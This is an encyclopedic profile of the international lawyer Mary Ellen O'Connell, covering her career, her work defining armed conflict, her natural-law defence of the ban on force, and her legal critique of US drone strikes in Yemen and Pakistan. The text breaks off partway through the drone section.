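# Mary Ellen O'Connell: scholar of international law on the use of force

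## Education, academic posts and the law she teaches

Mary Ellen O'Connell is an American professor of international law at the University of Notre Dame, in Indiana. Her main subject is the use of force, meaning military action by one state against another or on its territory, and she argues that the law permits it in only a few narrow cases. For more than a decade she has also applied that argument to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. She wants states to ban them.

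O'Connell (2023), in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, treats these weapons as the next step after drones, whose use outside war zones she had already opposed for years. Diplomats in Geneva have mostly discussed whether autonomous weapons would kill indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering on a battlefield. O'Connell thinks this overlooks whether anyone has a right to use force in the first place. A weapon whose software keeps learning might attack where nobody has that right, and she writes that its compliance with the rules of the battlefield would then be irrelevant.

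### From Northwestern to Munich

O'Connell grew up in Chicago during the Vietnam War, with a father in the Army Reserve and two uncles in the National Guard. *Mary Ellen O'Connell*, a University of Notre Dame profile that draws on an interview with her, traces her choice of work to a photograph of a girl burned by napalm and to a Catholic childhood of praying for peace. She told the interviewer she felt she could commit herself to "working for the end of war", and said her interest in this area of law comes out of her Catholicism.

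She took a history degree at Northwestern University, with highest honours, in 1980. She then studied in Britain on a Marshall Scholarship, earning a master's degree in international relations from the London School of Economics (1981) and an LLB in international law, with first class honours, from Cambridge (1982). She went on to Columbia Law School, where she won the prize for international law and graduated in 1985. Notre Dame Law School's *Prof. O'Connell Takes on New Role at Kroc, Retains Law School Position* records that she edited book reviews for Columbia's journal of transnational law. For three years at Columbia she was teaching and research assistant to Louis Henkin, a leading American scholar of human rights and foreign relations law, according to her biography at HCSS, a research institute in The Hague. In 1997 she helped to edit a volume of essays in his honour.

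After Columbia, she practised law at Covington & Burling, a Washington firm, from 1985 to 1988. In 1989 she became an associate professor at Indiana University's law school in Bloomington. Iraq invaded Kuwait the following year, and she soon took up the questions that followed. Notre Dame Law School's *Mary Ellen O'Connell* lists a 1991 article on the UN's response to the invasion and a 1992 article on the limits of UN intervention in civil wars.

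She went to Munich in 1993 on a German Humboldt fellowship and stayed at the Ludwig Maximilian University as a guest professor until 1995. She also held a fellowship at Cambridge's Lauterpacht centre for international law in 1994–95 and taught as a visitor at Johns Hopkins University's centre in Bologna from 1993 to 1998. These dates, from the 2024 CV on the website of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, overlap because several of the posts were part-time or visiting.

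### The Marshall Center

While she was in Munich, the US Department of Defense asked her to join a new teaching programme, and from 1995 to 1998 she worked at the George C. Marshall European Center for Security Studies in Garmisch-Partenkirchen. Her CV lists the post as "Associate Professor (Title X, Professional Military Educator)". Newspapers shorten this to phrases like "former military educator with the defence department", which appears in a press report collected in Notre Dame News' *Mary Ellen O'Connell*. A reader could easily take that to mean that she trained American soldiers.

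"Title X" is Title 10 of the United States Code, which covers the armed forces. One section, *Civilian faculty members at certain Department of Defense schools*, lets the Secretary of Defense hire civilians as professors, instructors and lecturers at a list of named schools. The Marshall Center was on that list until Congress removed it in 2006. The label therefore means that she was a civilian academic employed by the Defense Department under that law.

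According to Notre Dame, she taught dispute resolution, conflict prevention and the international law on the use of force to civilian and military defence officials from former Soviet-bloc states. The United States and Germany had opened the Marshall Center in June 1993 to help those states build democratic institutions after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Its original course ran for 19 weeks and took lieutenant colonels, colonels and civilians of similar rank, Kozaryn (1998) reported in *Marshall Center Curriculum, Student Body, Impact Grow* for the Defense Department's news service. Subjects included democratic control of the military and defence planning in a democracy.

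Some Americans did study there. *Defensive Diplomacy* (Peters, 1999) describes an 18-month programme that prepared US Army officers for postings in Europe and Central Asia, and says they mixed with the foreign students. O'Connell may have taught some of these officers, since *Having Coffee with Mary Ellen O'Connell* (Notre Dame Magazine, 2022) says only that her job "included" teaching students from former Soviet satellites. But nothing suggests that American troops were her main audience.

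The job seems to have influenced her politics. In the 2022 interview she said that the United States should have followed the Cold War with something like the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that rebuilt Western Europe after 1945, and should have taught the former satellites democracy "from the ground up", in the magazine's paraphrase. The Marshall Center was a small version of that. Its 1999 budget was $27.5 million, of which the Pentagon paid $25.6 million.

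### Ohio State and Notre Dame

O'Connell returned to the United States in 1998, spent a year as a visiting professor at the University of Cincinnati, and then worked at Ohio State University until 2005. In 2001 she became a senior fellow of its Mershon Center, which studies international security, and from 2002 she held the law school's William B. Saxbe professorship. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 happened while she was at Ohio State, and her articles from that time include *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense* and *The Legal Case Against the Global War on Terrorism*.

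Since 2005 she has held the Robert and Marion Short chair at Notre Dame Law School. She has taught international law, contracts and environmental law there, along with a course on protecting art and monuments in wartime. Within her first five years, the university's Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies also appointed her Research Professor of International Dispute Resolution. That title changed to Professor of International Peace Studies in 2022, though some university pages still use the old one.

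Cambridge awarded O'Connell a doctorate in July 2013, after she had held named chairs for eleven years. She received it under the university's "special regulations", which let Cambridge graduates submit published work in place of a thesis.

Outside Notre Dame, she chaired the International Law Association's committee on the use of force from 2005 to 2010 and was a vice-president of the American Society of International Law, the main professional body in her field in the United States, from 2010 to 2012. She spent 2014–15 in Princeton as a legal scholar at the Center of Theological Inquiry. In 2018 she held a Fulbright fellowship at the Norwegian Nobel Institute, gave the Breyer lecture at the Brookings Institution, and taught for a term at the University of Chicago. She returned there in 2022. A visit to St Andrews planned for 2020 was cancelled because of the pandemic. From 2023 to 2025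 she served on a Dutch-backed international commission on military AI.

O'Connell objects to unlawful force and has a strict view of what makes force lawful, but her record is not that of a pacifist. Dozens of her students joined the armed services with her full support, according to Williams in *Faculty Spotlight*, a law school profile from O'Connell's years as vice-president.

### When a state may use force

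The law on the use of force starts with Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945, which forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. In *What Remains of Law Against War*, O'Connell (2025) lists three limits on this prohibition. A state may defend itself under Article 51, the UN Security Council may authorize force under Articles 39 to 42, and a government may invite foreign forces to help it under a rule from outside the Charter. The list does not include invading a country to change its government, or rescuing a population from its rulers without the Council's authority.

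Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and only until the Security Council acts. The defending state must promptly report what it has done. O'Connell adds conditions from general international law. Attribution means that a state may direct its defence only at a state responsible for a significant armed attack on it. Necessity means that force must be needed for a legitimate defence, so a state that could end the danger by other means may not use it. Under proportionality, the response must be in proportion to the injury. Allies may join in only if the government in effective control of the attacked state asks them to.

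Her later arguments rely heavily on the attribution condition. Suppose a non-state armed group such as al-Qaeda attacks the United States from a country whose government had no part in the attack. On O'Connell's reading, the attack gives the United States no right of self-defence on that country's territory.

Many of her colleagues read Article 51 more broadly than she does. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, more than a hundred international lawyers signed a letter in Just Security, an online law journal, stating that a state may defend itself against an "actual or imminent" armed attack. O'Connell rejects the extension to imminent attacks, and in a 2021 paper she calls imminence an illusory standard. The difference did not matter in the case of Iran, because the signatories found no evidence of an imminent threat and she also condemned the war. It would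 matter if a government had good evidence that an attack was days away, and her critics can fairly ask whether that government would have to wait until it was attacked before using force.

The law on Security Council authorization is simpler than the law on self-defence, though authorization is hard to get. The Council may approve force when peaceful measures against a threat to peace or an act of aggression have proved inadequate, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw from Ukraine. O'Connell expects no major authorization in the foreseeable future, which leaves most governments that want to use force to argue that they are acting in self-defence.

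O'Connell regards the American-led defence of Kuwait in 1991 as lawful because Iraq had invaded the country and the Security Council had adopted resolutions to defend it. She considers the 2003 invasion of Iraq unlawful. The United States relied on the same resolutions, by then about thirteen years old, to justify invading Iraq and removing its government, and she ranks that among the weakest legal arguments it has made for using force.

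O'Connell argues that the prohibition on the use of force is still law, even though states break it often enough to raise doubt. She opens her article by conceding that the law against war "appears to be dead", but holds that the prohibition is a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty or practice may set aside, so violations weaken respect for it without changing its content. Not all international lawyers would accept the theory behind this argument, but the UN Charter's rules do not depend on it, because they bind the UN's members by treaty.

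### When a person may be killed

All of this belongs to the law on resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, which determines whether a state may use military force. Humanitarian law, the main part of the *jus in bello*, governs how the parties may fight once an armed conflict exists. It binds both sides, including one that started the war illegally. Its best-known texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949. O'Connell sums it up in four principles: distinction between civilians and combatants, necessity, proportionality and humanity.

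Two of those words also appear in the law on self-defence, with different meanings. When a state decides whether to go to war, proportionality means comparing its whole response with the injury it has suffered. When an officer plans an air strike, it means comparing the likely harm to civilians with the strike's military advantage. A war can pass one test and fail the other, as when a state commits war crimes in a lawful war of self-defence, or invades a neighbour illegally without harming civilians.

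Where there is no armed conflict, human rights law governs killing. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 6 forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily. In 2025 O'Connell wrote about an American strike that killed eleven people in a boat in the Caribbean. Her article, *US obliteration of Caribbean boat was a clear violation of international law*, which Salon republished, explains that in peacetime government agents may use lethal force only when immediately necessary to save a life. She cites the UN's principles for law enforcement officials, which allow intentional killing with firearms only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

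Opinio Juris' *War on Drugs at Sea* (2026), an analysis of similar strikes, also treats the right to life as the controlling rule when no one has shown that an armed conflict exists. It adds that the rule applies to the planning of an operation and the training of those who carry it out, as well as to the shooting itself. When it is unclear which body of law applies, O'Connell holds that the stronger protection of human rights law does.

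If police in a city at peace find a member of an armed group walking down the street, they must try to arrest him. They may shoot to kill only if he is about to take a life and they have no other way to stop him, even if he has built bombs for the group and is likely to build more. If the same man is fighting with his group in a battle against an army, a soldier may shoot him on sight, without warning him or trying to capture him, even if he is threatening nobody at that moment. The soldier must stop if the man surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and must not cause excessive harm to civilians in the attack.

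The man is equally dangerous in both places, and the only difference is whether an armed conflict is going on around him. After 2001 the United States said it was at war with terrorists across the world, and on that view soldiers could treat him on the street as they could in battle. To reject this view, O'Connell needed a definition of armed conflict that did not depend on what a government chose to call a war.

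## The study of what counts as armed conflict, and the major books

Nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush told Congress that the "war on terror" would last until "every terrorist group of global reach has been found, stopped and defeated". His officials meant "war" literally. They claimed a right to do things that peacetime law generally forbids: kill members of al-Qaeda without warning wherever they found them, hold them without trial, and search ships and seize cargo on the high seas.

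Until then governments had usually denied that they were involved in an armed conflict. A state that acknowledged one on its own soil was admitting that it had lost control, and it risked giving the rebels some legal standing. In the 1990s Russia refused to call the fighting in Chechnya an armed conflict, although its own Constitutional Court found that it was one.

In May 2005 the International Law Association set up a committee on the use of force, chaired by O'Connell, to work out what the law means by war. The association is a private body of lawyers, founded in Brussels in 1873. Its committees study unsettled questions and report to a conference every two years, and their reports do not bind governments. This committee had seventeen members from thirteen countries. Judith Gardam, an Australian specialist in humanitarian law, was the rapporteur, responsible for drafting.

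### The two criteria

The committee planned to finish by 2008, according to the International Law Association's *Use of Force* page, but that year it presented an interim paper in Rio de Janeiro, the *Initial report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* by O'Connell and Gardam (2008). Members of the association liked it but asked for more detail on the definition and more emphasis on the human rights that people keep during war. The association adopted the final version at The Hague in August 2010.

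No treaty contained a general definition of armed conflict, so the committee looked for one in customary international law, which forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The International Law Association's *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010) covers hundreds of violent episodes between 1945 and 2010. For each one, the members checked whether a court or the Security Council had called it an armed conflict. If neither had, they looked at whether the parties had applied humanitarian law and how officials, scholars and the press had described the fighting.

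They found two features in every armed conflict: organized armed groups, and fighting of some intensity between them. Signs of organization include a command structure, training, recruitment, communications and supplies. Intensity depends on factors such as the number of fighters, the weapons, casualties, destruction and duration. No single factor is decisive, and a high level of one can make up for a low level of another. A group need not control territory, and there is no minimum number of deaths. A government's declaration that it is at war may count as evidence of an armed conflict but cannot create one by itself.

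The best-known source for these criteria is a 1995 decision in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. So *What/When/Where is “War”?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, treated the committee's work as an endorsement of that decision. The committee's own contribution was the survey of state practice behind its work.

The definition of armed conflict affects countries that are not fighting, as well as the rules on killing and detention. In a war between states, a neutral country must not let either side use its territory, and both sides must leave that territory alone. The warring states may also stop and search the neutral country's merchant ships. A war with no geographical limits puts these rules in doubt, since it may reach into countries that have joined neither side.

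The definition also affects UN peacekeepers. A 1994 convention makes attacking them a crime, but does not cover an enforcement operation in which they fight as combatants in an international armed conflict. If a few shots could start an armed conflict, the convention would protect hardly anyone. Asylum law once seemed to depend on the definition too. In 2008 a British tribunal used the Tadić criteria to find an armed conflict in Mogadishu, which meant that Somalis from elsewhere could not claim asylum on that ground. A year later the European Court of Justice dropped this approach and told national authorities to assess the danger that the violence posed to civilians.

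### A bombing, a skirmish and an insurgency

A lone bomber does not meet the organization requirement for armed conflict. An organized group that plants one bomb does, but the attack is not intense enough to qualify unless it is part of a longer campaign of fighting. The committee pointed out that governments had treated the attacks in Bali, Madrid and London as crimes. After gunmen based in Pakistan attacked Mumbai in 2008, leaving 174 people dead, India and Pakistan both had suspects on trial within a year. But repeated attacks can amount to an armed conflict. Israel's Supreme Court decided in 2006 that the country was in a continuous armed conflict with several terrorist organizations, mainly because so many people had died on both sides.

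The Mumbai attack is a harder case than the committee allowed. The smallest armed conflict it could find was a thirty-hour battle that began when militants attacked an Argentine army base. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had called that an armed conflict because the attackers carried out a planned military operation against a military target. The Mumbai gunmen had also planned carefully, and they held out against Indian forces for nearly three days. They mostly attacked civilians, which is a real difference, but the committee relied more on the two governments' use of police methods and trials. This gives governments' choices a good deal of weight in a test that is supposed to rest on objective facts.

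O'Connell's committee disagreed with the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva body that promotes humanitarian law, about border skirmishes. In its 1952 commentary on the Geneva Conventions, the Red Cross wrote that any dispute between two states that leads their armed forces to intervene is an armed conflict, no matter how short it is or how few people die. The committee found that states do not act as if this were true. Thai and Cambodian soldiers exchanged rifle and rocket fire for about an hour in 2008, killing two Cambodians, and neither government called it an armed conflict. When North and South Korea fought at sea for 21 minutes in 2002, four South Korean sailors died, and officials called the fighting a clash or an incident.

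The Tadić decision only partly supports this. Its definition requires "protracted" violence between a government and an armed group, but only "a resort to armed force" between states. However, the same paragraph later mentions intensity requirements for both kinds of conflict, and the committee relied on that.

The low threshold is meant to protect soldiers as soon as the first shot is fired. When Syria shot down and captured an American pilot over Lebanon, US officials at first said he was entitled to be treated as a prisoner of war. President Reagan doubted this because nobody had declared war. The committee answered that states could apply humanitarian law to such prisoners by analogy, and probably should. But a captor can refuse to apply it that way. When Iran seized the crew of a small British naval vessel in 2007, it treated the matter as illegal entry and suggested it might put them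 on trial.

The definition works best on long insurgencies, where it often counts against the government. At the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, lawyers appointed to assist the court argued that there had been no armed conflict in Kosovo until NATO began bombing in March 1999. They said there had been only banditry and terrorism before then, so nobody could have committed war crimes. The judges considered the size of the Serbian response, the weapons and the spread of the fighting, and disagreed. They held that the rebels did not need to control territory for an armed conflict to exist. In a later case, the tribunal found that the Kosovo Liberation Army had a general staff, zone commanders and the beginnings of a military police.

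Mexico's drug gangs were harder to classify. They were rich and well armed, and the army had been fighting them since 2006. The committee decided that the fighting was not an armed conflict as of early 2010, but could become one if the gangs challenged the state for the right to govern. This was inconsistent with its statement elsewhere in the report that fighters need not have political goals. The committee could have avoided the inconsistency by relying only on the gangs' organization and the intensity of the fighting.

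### Ford's objections

Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and naval reserve officer who had been a diplomat in the Bush administration, criticized the committee's interim findings before the final report appeared. In *Assessing the Bush-Obama doctrine of “global” counter-terror “war”*, Ford (2009) argued that the committee had assumed its conclusion by measuring intensity one country at a time. Al-Qaeda had attacked embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, a warship in Yemen, and New York and Washington. Testing each country separately makes each attack look like an isolated incident. Under that approach, a group could go on killing thousands of people without ever being in an armed conflict, provided it struck somewhere new each time.

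He also thought the committee had compared the United States with the wrong countries. El Salvador and Sri Lanka had fought rebels at home, whereas the United States faced a group based abroad. In his view, Israel's operations against groups outside its territory and South African and Rhodesian raids on guerrilla bases in neighbouring states were better precedents. He took these to suggest that a state may pursue its attackers anywhere. He argued that because states make international law, law professors who preferred a different rule could not create one by agreeing with each other.

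Ford then turned to the committee's disagreement over when an armed conflict begins. Some members thought one large attack could start one, while others thought it began only when the victim fought back. Ford argued that the first view would have allowed Navy commandos to shoot dead an al-Qaeda cell in Detroit after 11 September. He argued that the second would mean no armed conflict existed when the United States decided to invade Afghanistan, and he could not see how the invasion could then have been self-defence.

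The final report answers the point about Afghanistan well. The right of self-defence arises from an armed attack, and no armed conflict has to exist first. The committee illustrated this with the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship that sank in March 2010 with the loss of 46 sailors. South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo. If that was correct, South Korea could have had a right to use force, provided there was evidence that further attacks were likely or the Security Council authorized it. But South Korea did not strike back, so there was no exchange of fighting and therefore no armed conflict. Ford had confused the law on resort to force with humanitarian law.

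Ford's precedents are more mixed. The Security Council repeatedly condemned the South African and Rhodesian raids, and a practice that other states reject is poor evidence of a rule permitting it. Still, Ford had published his examples a year before the committee wrote, in 2010, that it had received no evidence of state practice supporting a different conclusion. The final report covers Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon and the Israeli court decision, but does not discuss the two African cases.

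His complaint about geography was the strongest. By 2010 the committee had stopped tying armed conflict to national borders and instead tied it to the territory where organized groups are fighting, though it called its research on this point preliminary. The Tadić decision adds a complication because it extends humanitarian law to the whole territory of states at war, including places with no combat. The committee gave good reasons for doubting that al-Qaeda's scattered attacks had made the whole world a battlefield. But it did not establish exactly where a battlefield ends, and O'Connell's later case against drone strikes depends on that.

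The United States did not adopt the definition. In March 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, announced that the Obama administration was in an "armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban, and associated forces". The committee observed that the government had changed the label but was still killing without warning and detaining without trial.

### The books on war and enforcement

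O'Connell edited *What Is War?* (2012), which grew out of a conference the committee held at Notre Dame in September 2007. She had invited soldiers, war correspondents, historians, political scientists and ethicists to explain what their own fields mean by armed conflict. The committee found the peace researcher Peter Wallensteen especially helpful. His colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden keep a large database of wars, and they count a conflict once it has caused 25 battle-related deaths. A fixed number helps researchers compare hundreds of wars, but the lawyers rejected one because they could not find it in the law. The book includes both of the committee's reports alongside the papers.

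A definition is of limited use if a powerful government can ignore it, a problem O'Connell had addressed in *The Power and Purpose of International Law* (2008), published while the committee was still at work. She was responding to American writers who argued that states follow international law only when it suits them, so it is hardly law. She replied that international law does have sanctions. A state injured by a breach may take countermeasures, such as suspending its own duties under a treaty with the offender. The Security Council can impose economic sanctions or authorize force, and courts can hear claims. Enforcement often fails, but domestic law is still law even though many crimes go unpunished.

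These sanctions work badly against a permanent member of the Security Council. In her Georgetown Law Journal article, *What Remains of Law Against War*, O’Connell puts more weight on the reasons states obey without being forced to. She draws on legal scholars such as Roger Fisher and Thomas Franck, who linked obedience to clear rules made by a legitimate process. She also draws on political scientists whose research suggests that a norm weakens when an influential state breaks it and suffers little for it, because other states copy it. She thinks this happened after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and that influential states could reverse the process by obeying the law and restating it accurately. She cites South Africa, which took Israel to the International Court of Justice in 2023 over the war in Gaza, as a state already doing so.

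*The Art of Law in the International Community* (2019) examines why anyone should feel bound by international law on the use of force. It began as lectures in 2014 in memory of Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge jurist who argued in 1946 that international law needs natural law as well as the rules states make for themselves. O'Connell revives his theory and presents courts as the best substitute for war. She uses conflicts including those in Syria, Ukraine and Mali to test her account of why states disrespect the law.

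The most unusual feature of *The Art of Law in the International Community* is its use of aesthetics, the philosophy of beauty and art. Natural law has traditionally relied on religion, but many modern readers have different religions or none. O'Connell hopes the arts can give them another way to recognize moral truths and care about them. Jain (2021), reviewing the book in the American Journal of International Law, called her plea for creative ways of teaching and winning support for peaceful dispute settlement "both powerful and timely". This praises the arts as a means of persuasion, and a reader could agree with it while still doubting that beauty can help us determine what the law is.

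### The natural law argument

O'Connell's Georgetown article contains her fullest argument that the ban on force has survived the wars of recent decades. It can be set out in five steps:

1. States make positive law by consent, through treaties and custom, and they can unmake it in the same way. If enough of them seriously breach a positive rule, it may lapse.
2. Some rules, including the bans on genocide, torture and slavery, are peremptory, and states cannot weaken them even by reinterpreting them.
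3. A rule that consent cannot remove does not rest on consent. Peremptory rules therefore cannot be positive law, and the only other kind of law is natural law.
4. The ban on force is a peremptory rule. The UN Charter wrote it down in 1945 but did not create it.
5. People discover natural law through reason, observation of the natural world and openness to what philosophy and religion teach. Its validity does not depend on what states do, so breaches cannot end the ban on force.

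To support the third step, she points to the rule that states must keep their agreements. That rule cannot be another agreement, because something has to make the first agreement binding. She also cites the Nuremberg trials, where the Allies prosecuted crimes that were in no written code before the war. The Nazis had passed their racial laws by the correct German procedures, and she takes this as a warning about law with no moral foundation.

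She adds that the ban can expand but never shrink. She expects it to cover civil wars one day, though governments that start them do not currently violate it. She concedes that a rule nobody obeys may seem defunct whatever its source, but a natural law rule remains available, and states can return to it without negotiating a new treaty.

Legal positivists can attack the third step. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states has accepted and recognized as such, and it allows a later norm of the same kind to modify it. On this account, consent creates peremptory rules and can change them, though the threshold is very high. Similarly, in domestic law, Germany's constitution forbids any amendment to certain of its principles, but people wrote that prohibition at a known date. O'Connell can still ask why anyone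 should be bound by what they wrote. A positivist would answer that officials accept the constitution as law, and that legal systems need no deeper foundation.

James Green, a specialist in the law on the use of force, disputes the fourth step. He doubts that the ban is peremptory, partly because governments keep trying to change its scope by ordinary means. O'Connell replies that he starts in the wrong place, because those attempts are invalid if the ban is peremptory. That is true, but her reply assumes that the ban is peremptory, which is what Green questions.

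O'Connell leaves judges and legal scholars to decide what reason requires, which is close to what Ford complained about in 2009. Scholars of natural law have not always agreed with her. Thomas Aquinas and Hugo Grotius, both of whom she cites, accepted war as a punishment for serious wrongdoing, and Grotius also allowed it to rescue people from a tyrant. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that international law did not prohibit war until a 1928 treaty, but O'Connell rejects their history. Even if some ban on war is ancient, it is difficult to show by reason alone that it has always had the three narrow exceptions she gives it today.

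Her own committee used a different method, examining what states had done and what they believed the law required, as a positivist would. The two methods are compatible, since the definition of armed conflict may be a customary rule while the ban on force is not. But this makes the definition more vulnerable than the ban to changes in state practice. If states widely came to treat scattered terrorist attacks as war, the committee's evidence would be out of date.

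A positivist can also agree with O'Connell that the ban is still law, since governments that break it usually claim one of its exceptions, as Russia did in 2022 when it invoked self-defence. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state confirms the rule when it justifies its conduct by appealing to an exception. The disagreement matters in practice when states reinterpret the ban instead of openly breaking it. If nearly all governments came to accept that self-defence permits attacks on armed groups in countries that bear no responsibility for them, a positivist would have to conclude that the law had changed, while O'Connell would conclude that those governments were wrong.

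## The case against drone strikes outside combat zones

On 3 November 2002, CIA officers in Djibouti used a drone to fire missiles at a car in a thinly populated part of Yemen. *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones* (O'Connell, 2010) reports that all six people inside died, including a suspected al-Qaeda "lieutenant" and an American citizen. The Federalist Society, an American conservative lawyers' group, describes the target as the mastermind of the 2000 attack on the warship USS *Cole* and says six other people were killed. The Air Force flew all of America's drones at the time, but the CIA carried out this attack because the Air Force doubted it was legal.

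A UN investigator called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". The United States replied that the law of armed conflict permitted it and that the UN's human rights commission had no mandate to examine it.

O'Connell applies several tests to a strike like this. Someone must have committed an armed attack on the United States, and she accepts that the attacks of 11 September 2001 qualify. She considered the invasion of Afghanistan that October lawful self-defence. But the country where the United States uses force must also be responsible for the attack, and Yemen was not.

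The remaining possible justification was consent, which Yemen seems to have given quietly. O'Connell does not think this justified the strike, because a government can consent only to what it could lawfully do itself. Yemen was not using military force anywhere on its territory in 2002, so its own forces would have had to try to arrest the men in the car.

Because there was no fighting, the rules of war also did not apply. Even if they had, O'Connell holds that only members of the armed forces may kill in war without risking prosecution, and the people who fired worked for the CIA. Finally, the strike had to be necessary and proportionate. She thinks police work was the right course because, by her account, FBI agents had worked effectively with the Yemeni authorities after the *Cole* bombing. Police also may not kill a suspect's companions to reach him.

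Her critics mostly accept these facts but dispute the tests, and nearly all of their disagreement is about where she thinks the law of war stops applying.

### Pakistan, 2004–2009

The United States began drone strikes in Pakistan in 2004 and sharply increased them in 2008. Reuters counted 39 strikes in President Obama's first nine months in office, compared with 33 in the twelve months before. O'Connell's study of this campaign reaches the same conclusion as her analysis of Yemen, but the facts in Pakistan are more complicated.

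Pakistan had not attacked the United States, and it was unclear whether it had consented to the strikes. Its president protested against some of them, but its army or intelligence service reportedly helped with others, and the drones apparently flew from Pakistani airfields. O'Connell compares this with Uganda's intervention in Congo. Congo had invited Ugandan troops in, but the International Court of Justice held that they should have left once Congo signalled, even indirectly, that it wanted them gone.

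She also argues that there was no armed conflict in Pakistan until spring 2009, when the army fought the Taliban in Buner, so even open consent would not have made the earlier strikes lawful. That date is doubtful, because the army had fought militants in South Waziristan in 2004, in Swat from 2007 and in Bajaur in 2008, and some of this fighting looks intense enough to meet her own committee's definition of armed conflict. Even with an earlier date, the strikes would have been lawful only if Pakistan had asked for them as part of that fighting.

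O'Connell became more careful as she revised the study. In an early draft she wrote that the attacks "violated fundamental law", but she changed the verb to "appear to have violated" in the July 2010 version.

The abstract of the published version, *Killing with Combat Drones* (2012), contains her best-known figure. She writes that by October 2009, drone strikes had killed about 20 leaders and 750 to 1,000 "unintended victims". The numbers come from Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann, whose analysis for the New America Foundation covered 82 strikes since 2006. But their 750 to 1,000 is the total killed, including the 20 leaders, which leaves 730 to 980 other victims.

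Other counts differ much more. The counter-insurgency experts David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum estimated 700 deaths for 14 intended targets, or fifty for each target. The Long War Journal, a website that tracks the strikes, put civilians at only 10% of the dead. If that share applied to Bergen and Tiedemann's total, four or five civilians would have died for each leader.

These sources disagree mainly about whom to count. O'Connell counts everyone the United States did not specifically set out to kill, so a Taliban gunman who died beside his commander is an unintended victim. She argues that everyone is a civilian where there is no armed conflict, and that the United States knew little about most of the people it killed. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on her legal conclusion about Pakistan. The figure is therefore weak evidence against someone who thinks there was a war,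 because proportionality in war protects civilians, and the gunman would not count as one.

The attack on Baitullah Mehsud, a Taliban leader, illustrates O'Connell's objection better than the totals do. In August 2009 a drone strike hit him on the roof of his in-laws' house, where he was apparently attached to an intravenous drip. It killed him, his wife, her parents, seven men described as bodyguards and one described as a lieutenant. O'Connell argues that the CIA probably had detailed information only about Mehsud, and that people whose status is in doubt should count as civilians. She does not claim to know that every part of the attack was illegal. The law protects a fighter left defenceless by sickness, but Mehsud may still have been giving orders by telephone, and the bodyguards may have been fighters.

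Mehsud's followers soon regrouped under two new leaders. O'Connell uses this, and Kilcullen's testimony that the strikes were driving Pakistanis towards the extremists, to argue that the campaign failed the test of necessity, because force that cannot achieve a defensive purpose is not necessary for defence. She returned to the purpose of self-defence in *Forever Air Wars*, published in 2022, after American troops had left Afghanistan. Her argument about necessity is sound if the strikes were counterproductive, but the CIA's director believed they were disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership, and lawyers are not well placed to settle that disagreement.

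### The hearing in Congress

On 28 April 2010 O'Connell testified to a House subcommittee on whether drone strikes were legal. Her written statement, *Lawful Use of Combat Drones* (2010), begins by arguing that drones belong in a combat zone because they fire missiles and drop bombs, which police may not use under the peacetime limits on lethal force, and cannot give a warning first. She uses "combat zone" to mean an area where organized armed groups are fighting each other.

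O'Connell approves of drones within combat zones. She told the subcommittee that American forces should prefer them to high-altitude bombing in the coming battle for Kandahar, Afghanistan, because their cameras can show where civilians are. Later that year, in *The International Law of Drones* (2010), she allowed that police might one day use drones armed with rifles or other police weapons.

Jeff Flake, a Republican congressman, asked O'Connell about the man who had trained in Yemen and then tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his underwear. He asked whether a strike would have been lawful if the United States had known about the plot while the man was still in the training camp, and Yemen had given blanket approval. O'Connell answered that it would still have been unlawful, because it would not have been part of any armed conflict that Yemen was fighting.

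David Glazier, a law professor and former naval officer, objected that "battlefield" is a descriptive term, not a legal one. In his view, a member of the enemy's forces is a lawful target almost anywhere, subject to the rights of neutral countries. The U.S. House of Representatives transcript *Rise of the Drones II* (2011) records O'Connell's reply that her International Law Association committee had shown "without doubt" what armed conflict means. This does not really answer him, because the committee had defined when an armed conflict exists but had not settled where one ends.

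Another congressman asked whether the Taliban could lawfully attack drone operators at bases in the United States. Glazier thought they could attack military operators. O'Connell said no, because the United States was not a combat zone and was in Afghanistan only to help the Afghan government. Her rule is meant to restrain powerful states, but Glazier replied that it would let American forces fire missiles from home while remaining immune from attack themselves.

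Michael Lewis, a law professor who had flown in Navy fighters, made a related objection in a written submission. He thought the existing law of war was adequate for drones and was not tied to a battlefield. Members of al-Qaeda who fight, plan attacks or make bombs have lost their protection as civilians, and the law is meant to encourage them to regain it by leaving the group. Under O'Connell's rule they can instead regain it by crossing a border. Lewis argued that this would give al-Qaeda a safe haven and the freedom to choose when and where to strike next.

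O'Connell would say that such a man is not immune, because police can arrest him and the United States can help them. She has also suggested that foreign police might lawfully operate in a country without a working government, such as Somalia at the time. But police cannot reach him in some places, and there her rule leaves a dangerous person alone. She accepts this, partly because researchers have found that policing and politics end terrorist groups much more often than military force does.

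### Self-defence against armed groups

Even if Yemen and Pakistan did not attack the United States, the strikes may have been self-defence against al-Qaeda. Jordan Paust defends this view at length in *Self-Defense Targetings of Non-State Actors and Permissibility of U.S. Use of Drones* (2010). Article 51 of the UN Charter does not require the attacker to be a state. The drafters referred to states in Article 2(4), so they could have done the same in Article 51.

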